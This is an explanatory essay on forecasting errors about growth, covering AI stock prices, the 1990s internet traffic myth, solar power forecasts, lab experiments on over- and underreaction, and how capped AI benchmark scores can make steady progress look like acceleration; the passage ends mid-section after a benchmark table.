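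These results support only part of the case against investors. Investors were wrong if they expected another boom after prices doubled, or if they treated a crash as certain. They would have been about right to expect an ordinary return with an unusually high risk of a crash.

A rise was more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile, when companies were issuing many new shares, when young companies had risen more than old ones and when the rise had accelerated. But 40 cases is a small sample, and they are not independent, since four of them belong to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. The higher risk of a crash also appeared in data from other countries between 1985 and 2014, as did the warning signs of volatility and share issuance.

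### AI shares in 2025 and 2026

AI-linked shares were still outperforming the rest of the market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Vanguard's *Setting realistic expectations* (2026). They then fell sharply. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. In December, 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

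The fall does not prove that investors had been extrapolating. Reuters linked it to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the effect of the midterm elections on data-centre construction. Such news can surprise investors who were not biased, and someone who had put the chance of a large fall at one in five may have judged the risk correctly. Showing bias would require evidence of what investors expected before the fall and whether earlier gains had raised those expectations.

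The available surveys do not suggest wild optimism. In April 2025, just after the United States announced new tariffs and share prices dropped, the average expected return for the next year among the clients in Giglio and colleagues' study was below zero for the first time since the survey began in 2017. By the end of 2025 the S&P 500 had risen by more than 30%. If these investors were extrapolating, they were projecting the recent fall in prices forward, and this made their forecasts too low.

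Most individual investors expected ordinary gains in 2026. In a survey reported in *Motley Fool 2026 stock market outlook*, 57% predicted that the market would return between 4% and 9% that year, 11% predicted 10% or more, and only 3% expected a fall of 10% or more. But the survey asked about the whole market, so investors could have held moderate views about shares in general and very optimistic ones about AI companies.

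Even if investors assumed that AI shares would keep rising because they had risen recently, that would be weak evidence about how people forecast AI itself. A share price already reflects what buyers think a company will earn, so a company can grow as fast as everyone predicted without its shares doing unusually well. In December 2025 Vanguard expected AI to bring an economic boom in the United States, yet forecast returns of only 4% to 5% a year for American shares over the next five to ten years. It argued that share prices already reflected high expected earnings at technology companies and that investors were underestimating new competitors.

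Greenwood and Shleifer note that surveys can predict inflation and employment growth quite well, and suggest that returns may be harder to predict because they depend on prices set by trading. Technical progress has no price that adjusts in advance to cancel out expected growth. Projecting recent trends forward can therefore mislead people about shares but still work well when growth persists.

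## The case that technology booms produce inflated forecasts

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies, their investors and the US government widely believed that internet traffic was growing more than twelvefold a year, when it was doubling. This was a persistence error about the technology rather than about share prices. Forecasters of company profits and national economies have made milder versions of the same error. But forecasters of solar power underestimated its growth for more than a decade, so a boom doesn't always inflate forecasts. The risk of inflated forecasts seems greatest when a boom is short and people notice it because it is unusual.

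### How fast internet traffic grew

In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The department got the figure from UUNET, one of the largest long-distance carriers of internet traffic. At that rate, traffic would have grown by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, every year.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, checked the claim in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998). Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation had funded the main American backbone, the long-distance links that join local networks, and had measured its traffic precisely. Private companies then took over and released few figures, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate traffic from indirect evidence. About 20 million home accounts were online for some 25 hours a month each and received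 about 5,000 bits a second while connected, or roughly 1,000 terabytes a month in total. Offices had more computers than homes, so Coffman and Odlyzko reasoned that all traffic together must be at least 2,000 terabytes. Traffic at the points where networks exchange data suggested about 4,000.

They concluded that traffic doubled every year in the early 1990s, grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996 together, and went back to doubling in 1997. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the estimates to 2000. The table compares these estimates with the traffic that two growth rates would have produced from the 1996 level.

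| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If it doubled every year | If it doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 6,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 24,000 | 37 million |

Yearly doubling stays within the estimated range throughout. Doubling every 100 days gives a figure more than 1,000 times too high by the end of 2000.

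The claim that internet usage was doubling every three months had been roughly true for two years. In the Wall Street Journal story *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen attributes that growth to web browsers and flat-rate pricing, which turned a tool for academics into a consumer service. That change could happen only once, but in September 2000 a UUNET executive was still telling reporters that usage had doubled every three months for five years.

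Odlyzko's *Internet growth* shows that anyone could easily have caught the mistake. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, then six years later each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000. Odlyzko blames innumeracy. The claim survived partly because so few of the people who repeated it compounded the rate, so a poor grasp of exponential growth helped to keep this forecast too high.

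Nearly everyone also relied on the same source. Dreazen found that WorldCom, UUNET's parent company, was the only source for the figure in reports by the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission. People familiar with the company told him that UUNET routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom officials later said the figure had always referred to capacity. There were clues by early 1998, when the company's head of internet operations told an interviewer that its internet revenue was doubling each year and the bandwidth of its links was growing tenfold, although UUNET had not cut its prices to match.

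### Building for traffic that never came

Telecom companies laid cable for the traffic they expected. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* reports that the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Better equipment meanwhile let each fibre carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold while demand rose about fourfold.

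Four years of doubling would be a 16-fold rise, so why did demand grow so much less? The internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Voice calls used 45% and were growing by 10%, and private corporate lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. After four years the total would be

0.45 × 1.1^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.10 × 2^4 ≈ 4.0

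times its starting level. Odlyzko says the industry made two mistakes: it assumed a far higher growth rate for internet traffic, and it applied that rate to the whole network. If internet traffic really had grown 12.6-fold a year, its 10% share alone would have pushed total demand up about 2,500-fold, and even the 500-fold expansion would have been too small. The building boom was a sensible response to a false number.

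By 2002, according to Dreazen, only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy. Figures like the 2.7% exaggerate the waste. Some analysts quoted in Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber optic firms* objected that they counted fibre laid for later use to avoid digging up the streets again. Estimates also varied widely. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reports that Merrill Lynch put the share of American capacity in use at 3% in 2001 and 10.7% a year later. But much of the spare fibre probably never became useful. Odlyzko thinks in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) that companies left a lot of it unlit because better fibre came along.

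Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, went bankrupt even though it had forecast traffic growth correctly. Odlyzko learned while consulting on lawsuits after the crash that the company had planned for traffic to double every year. It expected rivals to have trouble getting ships, permits and special fibre, but many new companies that wrongly expected much faster growth entered the market.

Forecasters had judged an earlier telecommunications boom well. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970 and passed 150,000. At that rate, the country would have had about 200 billion modems by 2000. Forecasts made around 1970 instead predicted growth of 25% to 30% a year, and Coffman and Odlyzko report that this seems to have been right for the 1970s.

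### How long companies and countries keep growing fast

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) examined how often fast growth fades, using almost all listed American companies from 1951 to 1998. They counted how many grew faster than the median company five years in a row. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% (0.5^5) would do so. The actual share was 3.0% for earnings, 3.6% for operating income before depreciation and 6.3% for sales.

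Rapid earnings growth in one year was therefore almost no help in predicting growth in the next. Sales growth did persist, and long runs of it were twice as common as they would be by chance. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep its sales growing by cutting prices or opening new shops, but that competition reduces its profits. The use of a new technology is more like sales than profits, so the earnings result probably makes technological growth look more short-lived than it is.

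Stock analysts have overestimated the growth of the companies they were most optimistic about. Chan and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by analysts' long-term earnings forecasts from 1982 onwards. In the top group, the median forecast was 22.4% a year, which would multiply earnings by 2.7 in five years. The median company's earnings grew by 9.5% a year, which multiplies them by 1.6. The group's true median was probably lower, because the 9.5% leaves out companies that disappeared.

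Analysts may have had reasons to be optimistic besides extrapolation. They work for brokerage firms that earn money when clients trade and when companies hire them as bankers, and their forecasts were too high even for the bottom group, which grew by 2% rather than the 6% they expected. The gap between the groups is better evidence on persistence, since equal optimism about every company would leave it unchanged. Analysts expected the top group to outgrow the bottom one by 16.4 percentage points a year, but the actual difference was 7.5 points.

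National economies show a similar pattern. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in income per person from one decade to the next. The correlation between neighbouring decades was between 0.24 and 0.36, and a country kept about 0.3 of its lead over the average. When average growth is 2%, a country that has grown by 8% a year should therefore expect about

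2% + 0.3 × (8% − 2%) = 3.8%

over the next decade. Pritchett and Summers applied a version of this rule, which also allowed for a country's income level, to China. Its economy stood at $8.9 trillion in 2013.

| Assumption | Growth per person, 2013–2023 | Growth per person, 2023–2033 | Size of economy in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2000–2010 continues | 9.7% | 9.7% | $60 trillion |
| Growth slows to 7% | 7.0% | 7.0% | $36 trillion |
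| Typical fading | 5.0% | 3.3% | $21 trillion |

According to China's official figures, its growth per person was between 5% and 6% a year in the first of those decades, much closer to the typical slowdown than to a continuation of its earlier growth. India's was about 5%, roughly midway between the 4.2% that the rule predicted and its recent rate of 6%.

Professional forecasters expect unusually fast or slow growth to fade, but apparently by too little. In the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2014 to 2018, countries kept 48% of their lead or lag in growth from the previous decade, but only 26% in similar historical data. Fast growth was more persistent than slow growth, with faster-than-average countries keeping 44% of their lead and slower ones keeping 7% of their lag.

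Extrapolation works very well for growth that is already close to average. Denmark's income per person grew by 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916. Pritchett and Summers calculate that projecting that rate forward from 1916 would have predicted Denmark's income per person in 2010 to within about 1%.

Given these results, a useful default for forecasters is to move an unusual growth rate most of the way back to the average. For companies and countries, that average comes from hundreds of others, but it is much harder to say what a new technology's growth should fall back to. For internet traffic, the best guide was its own growth before 1995, which would have given the right answer.

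### The hype cycle

Many people in the technology industry think inflated forecasts are a normal stage in a technology's life. The research firm Gartner has published a chart of this idea, the hype cycle, every year since 1995. As Gartner describes it, a breakthrough or product launch attracts publicity, and expectations rise to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations". Early users then get disappointing results, and interest falls into a "Trough of Disillusionment". In the last two stages, people learn what the technology is good for and it comes into wide use. Each year's chart places a selection of technologies along this curve.

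If the curve described most technologies, they should move along it from one chart to the next. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany checked this against Gartner's past charts. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved along the curve even roughly as expected. More than 50 had appeared in only one year.

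The Economist extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle from excitement through disappointment to wide use. It also estimated that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover. If the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that do recover, then about half of all the technologies went through a boom and a bust. The other half either caught on without a bust or never attracted great excitement.

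Even that half doesn't show how often people overestimate new technologies, because of how Gartner chooses technologies for the chart. Gartner (2016) says it distils more than 2,000 technologies into a short list of the most promising. Technologies get onto such a list when people are already excited about them, and unusual excitement tends to fade, just as unusual growth does. The list also leaves out technologies that people underestimated. One of Mullany's conclusions, as summarised in *Worth Reading* (2020), was that nobody noticed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream.

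Almost any technology's history can be made to fit Gartner's hype cycle afterwards, because the curve has no units and Gartner doesn't forecast how far interest will drop. Once interest falls, the earlier level can be called a peak, and if the technology later succeeds, the fall can be called a trough. A study described in Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* tested the cycle more strictly by comparing it with public data on generative AI. It found that the technology's popularity was growing at a time when the cycle put it in the trough.

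### Solar power

Solar power was also a boom, and official forecasts of it were far too low. World solar capacity rose from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 700 in 2020, about a third a year. Throughout that period the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published scenarios in which yearly installations stayed roughly level or grew slowly. A well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra shows successive scenarios as nearly flat lines branching off the steeply rising curve of actual installations.

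The agency replies that its scenarios describe what would happen under particular government policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair point about any one edition. But governments and companies used the scenarios for planning, and each year the agency raised the starting level without raising the growth rate much.

Cost forecasts missed in the same direction. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year. Over ten years, costs fall by a total of 23% at 2.6% a year, 46% at 6%, and 80% at 15%.

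Exponential growth bias doesn't explain this very well, because the projections came from computer models that compound correctly. The modellers assumed that a decades-long decline would slow sharply. This was also a persistence error, but they expected the trend to end too soon.

### Long trends and short bursts

Solar power and internet traffic are well-known cases because the forecasts were so bad, so they may be as unrepresentative as the technologies on Gartner's charts. Studies that score many forecasts are a better guide. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reports that judges considered about 80% of their computing and communications forecasts correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He attributes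 the difference to steady, long-running improvements in the cost and performance of computing, which the forecasters could extrapolate.

Most of the wrong forecasts were for innovations that didn't arrive on time, which supports the case that people expect too much. But a list of expected inventions can hardly show any other kind of mistake, because it leaves out inventions the forecasters didn't imagine.

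Numerical trends avoid that problem, because a forecast can miss in either direction. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the cost histories of 53 technologies, went back to each past year and projected the recent trend forward using only the data available by then. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Someone who estimates the trend from m years of data and projects it τ years ahead can expect an error with variance

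K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows with the square of τ because the same mistake adds to the error in every year of the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error is 3.9K with 20 years of data and 7.7K with two. The real errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the theory predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for a shock in one year carrying over into the next.

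According to the formula, a short record makes forecasts less accurate but no more likely to be too high than too low. The upward bias comes from the way people choose which trends to project. Hardly anyone quoted internet growth rates in 1993, when traffic was doubling every year. The figure that spread came from two exceptional years, and people repeated it because it was astonishing. If people notice a trend because its latest growth is extraordinary, forecasts based on a short record will usually be too high. Farmer and Lafond's data are also biased towards successful technologies, since researchers are more likely to keep long records of them.

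The price of solar panels had been falling since the 1970s, so by 2010 forecasters had over thirty years of data. They also had less reason to expect an early limit than forecasters of internet traffic did. Solar power supplied well under 1% of the world's electricity, and falling costs made its growth easier to pay for. Yearly installations rose roughly eightfold between 2010 and 2020 while the cost per unit fell by 80%, so yearly spending had to rise by only about 60%. By contrast, if internet traffic had kept doubling every 100 days, it would have run into limits almost at once, because people had slow modems and used them for less than an hour a day.

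Solar forecasters could also check their figures against records from many manufacturers and governments. Internet traffic was harder to measure, but independent figures existed. JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in May 1998, and in its press release it cited brisk use of the new capacity as evidence of pent-up demand. The daily figures on its website show that traffic rose by less than a third. Coffman and Odlyzko wrote of the wider myth that there had always been plenty of evidence, but no interest in looking at it.

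## The case that the kind of data decides the direction of the error

Forecasters of solar power expected a long, steady trend to end sooner than it did, while forecasters of internet traffic expected a short burst to last. One habit could explain both mistakes. In experiments, people respond too similarly to flukes and lasting changes, so they tend to overreact to flukes and underreact to lasting changes. If the habit is general, whether people expect too much growth or too little depends largely on the kind of data. The evidence is good for numbers that fluctuate around an average and for processes that switch between two states, but few experimenters have tested the idea on numbers that grow.

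Researchers in this field say that people overreact when they revise a forecast by more than new information justifies, and underreact when they revise it by less.

### Numbers that fall back to their average

To measure overreaction, an experimenter needs data in which the correct response is known. A first-order autoregressive process is the simplest choice. Each value depends on the one before:

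next value = persistence × present value + noise.

The noise is a random number that averages zero, and persistence lies between 0 and 1. If persistence is 0, the present value does not affect the next one, and the best forecast is the long-run average, which is zero here. If persistence is 1, every change is permanent, and the best forecast is the present value. For values in between, the effect of a change fades over time. With a persistence of 0.6, someone who sees a value of 50 should forecast 30 for the next period and 18 for the one after.

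Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, found that people overreact to the latest value in such data, more so when persistence is low and when they forecast further ahead. In the main experiment, 207 people recruited online each saw 40 past values of a series with one of six levels of persistence, which the instructions called a "stable random process". In each of the next 40 rounds, they predicted the next two values, then saw how the first prediction had turned out. They earned more for accurate forecasts.

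The researchers then calculated how much participants' forecasts rose when the present value was one unit higher, which is the persistence the forecasts imply. The last two columns of the table apply the results to a present value of 50.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Correct forecast | Typical forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 10 | 31 |
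| 0.4 | 0.77 | 20 | 38.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 40 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |

Participants adapted to the data, but only about half as much as they should have. They treated pure noise as if almost half of each surprise would carry over into the next period. When changes were permanent, their forecasts were almost exactly right.

Overreaction shrinks as persistence rises partly because relying on the latest value becomes a better strategy. Afrouzi and colleagues add a psychological explanation. The correct forecast is a weighted average of the present value and the long-run average:

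forecast = persistence × present value + (1 − persistence) × long-run average.

People have to estimate the long-run average, and the latest value comes to mind most easily, so it influences their estimate too much. If they take the average to be a share *w* of the latest value when it is actually zero, their forecasts imply a persistence of ρ + (1 − ρ)*w*, where ρ is the true persistence. In the row for ρ = 0.6, the implied persistence of 0.85 corresponds to a *w* of about 0.63. In the other rows with ρ below 1, *w* is between 0.45 and 0.62. When ρ is near 1, a wrong estimate of the average barely affects the forecast because the average has almost no weight in it.

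Two further experiments support this explanation. One marked the true average with a red line on the graph, and the other had participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before each forecast. Either change reduced the overreaction in forecasts of the next value by about two-thirds. Afrouzi and colleagues also ran the task with 204 computer science and electrical engineering students at MIT. They told half of them the exact form of the equation, though not its numbers, but those students still overreacted as much as the others.

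### Noticing that something has changed

The rules behind those series never changed, but in technology they sometimes do. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give an example of a false alarm and an example of a missed change. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers turning to an X-ray manufacturing method and moved resources into it, but the industry never switched. A decade earlier, the bicycle company Schwinn had dismissed mountain bikes as a fad, and it lost its lead in the American market as a result.

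Massey and Wu studied such judgments with two urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. A computer starts by drawing from the red urn, putting each ball back. Before each draw, it has a fixed chance of switching permanently to the blue urn. Participants know what is in each urn and how likely a switch is, but they see only the balls drawn.

Suppose the first ball is blue. In a stable, noisy setting, the red urn is 60% red, the blue urn is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch is 2% per draw. In 1,000 runs, the computer would switch to the blue urn before the first draw in 20, and 12 of those would produce a blue ball. It would stay with the red urn in the other 980, and 392 of those would also produce a blue ball. The chance that it has switched is therefore 12/(12 + 392), or about 3%.

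In an unstable, clear setting, one urn is 90% red, the other is 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%. Out of 1,000 runs, 200 switch and produce 180 blue balls, while the other 800 produce 80. After the same blue ball, the chance that a switch has happened is now 180/(180 + 80), or 69%.

For later draws it is easier to use odds, the chance that the computer has switched divided by the chance that it hasn't. After each blue ball,

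new odds = *d* × (old odds + *q*)/(1 − *q*),

where *q* is the chance of a switch and *d* is how many times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn than from the red one. Here *d* is 1.5 in the noisy setting and 9 in the clear one. After a red ball, one divides by *d* instead of multiplying.

| Blue balls in a row from the start | Chance of a switch, stable and noisy | Chance of a switch, unstable and clear |
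|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 69% |
| 2 | 7% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 99.7% |

Someone who paid attention only to the balls would give the same answer in both settings. An answer of 60% after three blue balls would be far too high in one setting and far too low in the other. Massey and Wu use the term "system neglect" for a milder form of this mistake, in which people respond mainly to the signal (the balls) and too little to the system that produced it (the contents of the urns and the chance of a switch). People should therefore be most prone to overreact in stable, noisy settings and to underreact in unstable, clear ones.

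The cleanest test compared sequences with nearly the same correct answer. Three red balls followed by three blue ones, from 60% urns with a 5% chance of a switch, imply a 41% chance that the computer has switched. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red, from 80% urns with a 15% chance of a switch, implies the same 41% but looks much less like a switch. The 32 students tended to guess too high when a suggestive sequence came from a stable, noisy system, and too low when an unremarkable sequence came from an unstable, clear one. If they had used all the information, their errors would have been about the same in both cases. For 29 of them, most comparisons between settings went in the predicted direction.

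In another experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They should have predicted blue once the chance that the ball would come from the blue urn passed 50%. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first did so when the chance was only 11% on average. In the most unstable and clear setting, the average was 90%. Part of that excess over 50% was unavoidable, because a single blue ball in the clear setting raises the chance from 20% to about 75%. But a perfect forecaster would not have predicted blue at 11%.

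Massey and Wu's theory predicts where people will overreact more, but not whether they will overreact at all. Students in the first experiment estimated probabilities and underreacted in 11 of 12 settings. Students in the third experiment predicted colours, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. Both experiments showed system neglect, but the overall direction of the error depended on the task.

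The screen also showed the students the contents of the urns and the chance of a switch throughout the experiment. Someone judging whether a technology has entered a new phase has to estimate how often such changes happen and how reliable the latest figures are. Without those estimates, nobody can say whether a given reaction is too strong.

### Weak and strong evidence

Most earlier experiments on how people update their beliefs found underreaction. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that this was because those experiments used only fairly strong evidence. They told 500 participants about a green deck of cards with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card and estimated the chance that it came from each deck.

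If the green deck is 90% spades and the purple deck 90% diamonds, drawing a spade means a 90% chance that the deck is green. Participants underestimated that chance for decks like these. They began to overreact when the more common suit made up less than about 60% of each deck, a range that earlier experiments of this type had left out. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was.

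Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people usually know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they move their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. In one version of their model,

perceived strength = *k* × (true strength)^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Strength here is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Suppose β is 0.5 and people judge 60% decks correctly. They would then treat a 52.5% deck as a 55% one, and a 90% deck as a 72% one. Overreaction to one weak signal is therefore small in absolute terms, but it can add up for someone who follows the news every day.

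The pattern also appeared outside card games. Basketball fans reading about an imaginary game overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Nobody knows the correct belief in financial markets, so Augenblick and colleagues compared the movement in beliefs with the uncertainty it removed. If a belief moves back and forth without getting closer to certainty, people are reacting to noise. In about 20 years of S&P 500 option prices, beliefs moved too much when an option had months to run, and about the right amount or too little in its last two weeks.

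### Trends on a graph

People also seem to have a typical trend in mind. When they extend a line on a graph, they usually make it rise or fall less steeply than before. Psychologists call this trend damping. It may happen because people start from the last point and don't move far enough from it.

Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested in 2013 whether people flatten trends because they stay too close to the last point, and rejected that explanation. They found that people continue shallow trends and levelling-off curves too steeply, whereas staying too close to the last point would flatten those as well. The other graphs in a session influenced people's forecasts, but people who saw only one graph still made both kinds of error. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people expect trends to resemble those they have met in everyday life.

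Trend damping may often be sensible, because fast-growing companies and countries usually slow down. Flattening an unusually steep trend is reasonable when one knows nothing else about it, but it is a mistake when there is good evidence that the trend will last, as there was for the falling cost of solar panels.

### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers have explained these results in several ways, and the explanations make different predictions.

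Diagnostic expectations are forecasts that exaggerate whatever the latest news has made more likely. Shleifer (2016), in *Survey Expectations in Finance and Macroeconomics*, traces the idea to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge a group by its most distinctive features, even when those features are rare. In *The Return of Survey Expectations* (2019), he applies it to stock analysts. Companies with very fast earnings growth do include more future Googles than other companies do, but fewer than analysts expect. The usual formula is

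forecast = correct forecast + θ × (correct forecast now − correct forecast before the news),

where θ measures the size of the bias. Afrouzi and colleagues estimate a θ of 0.34 in their data, so their participants reacted about a third too strongly to news.

The formula fails for pure noise. If the present value doesn't help predict the next one, the correct forecast doesn't change, so the formula implies no overreaction. But participants overreacted most in this case. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) have since proposed a version of diagnostic expectations in which people overreact more to weak signals and in longer forecasts.

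A second explanation is that people assume a typical level of persistence and adjust it too little. If so, they should overreact when true persistence is below that level and underreact when it is above. In *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, Afrouzi and colleagues object that they found no underreaction at high persistence. A typical level close to 1 could explain that, but participants' longer-term forecasts are harder to reconcile with this idea.

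Imagine two people who see a value of 50 in a series with a persistence of 0.6. Both forecast 42.5 for the next period, when they should say 30. One believes that persistence is 0.85. The other knows it is 0.6 but believes that the long-run average is about 31 instead of zero. Their forecasts soon diverge:

| Periods ahead | Correct forecast | Wrong persistence | Wrong average |
|---|---|---|---|
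| 1 | 30 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 22 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 31 |

Someone who misjudges only the persistence of a surprise still expects it to fade eventually. Afrouzi and colleagues found that overreaction did not fade in forecasts ten periods ahead, so misjudged persistence cannot fully explain it. For growth, this suggests that a good year can change what people consider normal as well as their forecast for the next year.

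Limited attention is a third explanation. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) models people who notice the most striking features of a situation and then process them imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction when a situation is complex and the signals are noisy. If attention is the problem, redirecting it should reduce the error, as the red line did. But limited attention can also make people fall back on a typical process or rely on the latest value, so the evidence for it does not rule out the other explanations.

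The direction of the error also depends on the question people have to answer. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants underreacted when they judged the hidden state of a process but overreacted when they used the same information to forecast its outcomes. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, describe the same split in the wider literature. Someone might therefore be slow to accept that a technology has entered a faster phase and still raise next year's forecast too much after one good result.

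### What the explanations imply for growth

Almost none of these experiments used data that grew by a percentage, and hardly any used data that might be self-accelerating. The argument below is therefore an inference from how people respond to fluctuating numbers in simpler tasks to how they would respond to a fluctuating growth rate.

Suppose a quantity has grown by about 40% a year, then grows by 70% in one year. If the extra 30 points are pure noise, the correct forecast is still 40% a year. People who treat growth rates the way Afrouzi and colleagues' participants treated noise would expect 45% of the surprise to last and forecast 53.5% a year. Over five years, they would expect the quantity to grow 8.5-fold instead of 5.4-fold. After a year of 10% growth, they would underestimate future growth, expecting only 3.2-fold over five years.

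If growth has permanently risen to 70%, the quantity will grow 14.2-fold and the forecast of 8.5-fold is 40% too low, but if the good year was a fluke, the same forecast is much too high. For the following year alone, a forecast of 53.5% growth is right on average if 45% of such jumps are permanent. Whether people are overreacting therefore depends on how often such jumps last, the sort of fact that Massey and Wu's students neglected.

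The next table applies each explanation to three kinds of growth. Each entry compares people's forecasts with the best possible forecast from the same data.

| Explanation | Steady exponential growth | Noisy exponential growth, after an unusually good year | A lasting rise in the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic expectations | No error, since there is no news | No error if the good year says nothing about later ones | Too high while evidence of the rise comes in |
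| Latest value shapes people's idea of the average | No error | Too high, even for distant years | Too high at first if such rises are rare, then about right |
| Defaulting to a typical process | Too low if growth is unusually fast | Too high for the next year, less so for later ones | Too low if the new rate is unusually fast |
| System neglect | Little or no error | Too high if real changes are rare | Too low if the data are clear and changes are common |

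The explanations differ most on steady, fast growth. Only the explanation that people default to typical trends predicts that they will expect such growth to slow too soon, so it fits the solar forecasts best. For noisy data, most of the explanations imply that forecasts will be too high after good years and too low after bad ones. Forecasts will be too high on average only if people notice a trend mainly after its good years, as they did with internet traffic.

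All the entries concern persistence errors. Exponential growth bias would lower every forecast in the table and could outweigh an overreaction to a good year.

If the growth rate itself kept rising, people's forecasts would probably be too low, especially if they based their idea of normal growth partly on earlier, slower years. To keep up, they would have to extrapolate the rise in the growth rate, as forecasters did in the laboratory markets where prices grew faster than exponentially.

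Finally, persistence depends on whether a person looks at the level or the growth rate. In the example of a 70% year that was a fluke, the extra growth permanently raises the level but does not help predict later growth rates. The level on a logarithmic scale then has a persistence of 1, while the growth rate has a persistence of 0. A forecaster who starts from the latest level and applies the long-run growth rate will be right, while one who projects the latest growth rate will overreact. Two people reading the same chart of AI time horizons may therefore make opposite errors if one extends the long-run line and the other extrapolates the jump between the last two models.

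## When data without self-acceleration appear to show it

A jump between two AI models, or even several years of rising growth, is weak evidence that growth is feeding on itself. Growth with a ceiling can look as if it is speeding up, and so can steady growth measured with noise. Analysts can add to the illusion by choosing which dates, systems and tests to compare. In an example below, steady growth appears to speed up by half or more about one time in five. The same noise can also hide a real acceleration, so not every apparent acceleration should be dismissed.

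### Test scores with a ceiling

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls continuously as x rises towards its ceiling, K, but the amount gained per year, rx(1 − x/K), increases until x reaches half of K. Anyone who looks only at the yearly gains therefore sees growth speed up until that point.

Scores on most AI benchmarks cannot exceed 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe them with an S-curve:

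score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. In the table below, ability improves at a constant pace that raises α(C − D) by 1 every year.

| Year | α(C − D) | Score | Gain in percentage points | Percentage growth of the score |
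|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | – | – |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 164% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 151% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 126% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 86% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 20% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 8% |

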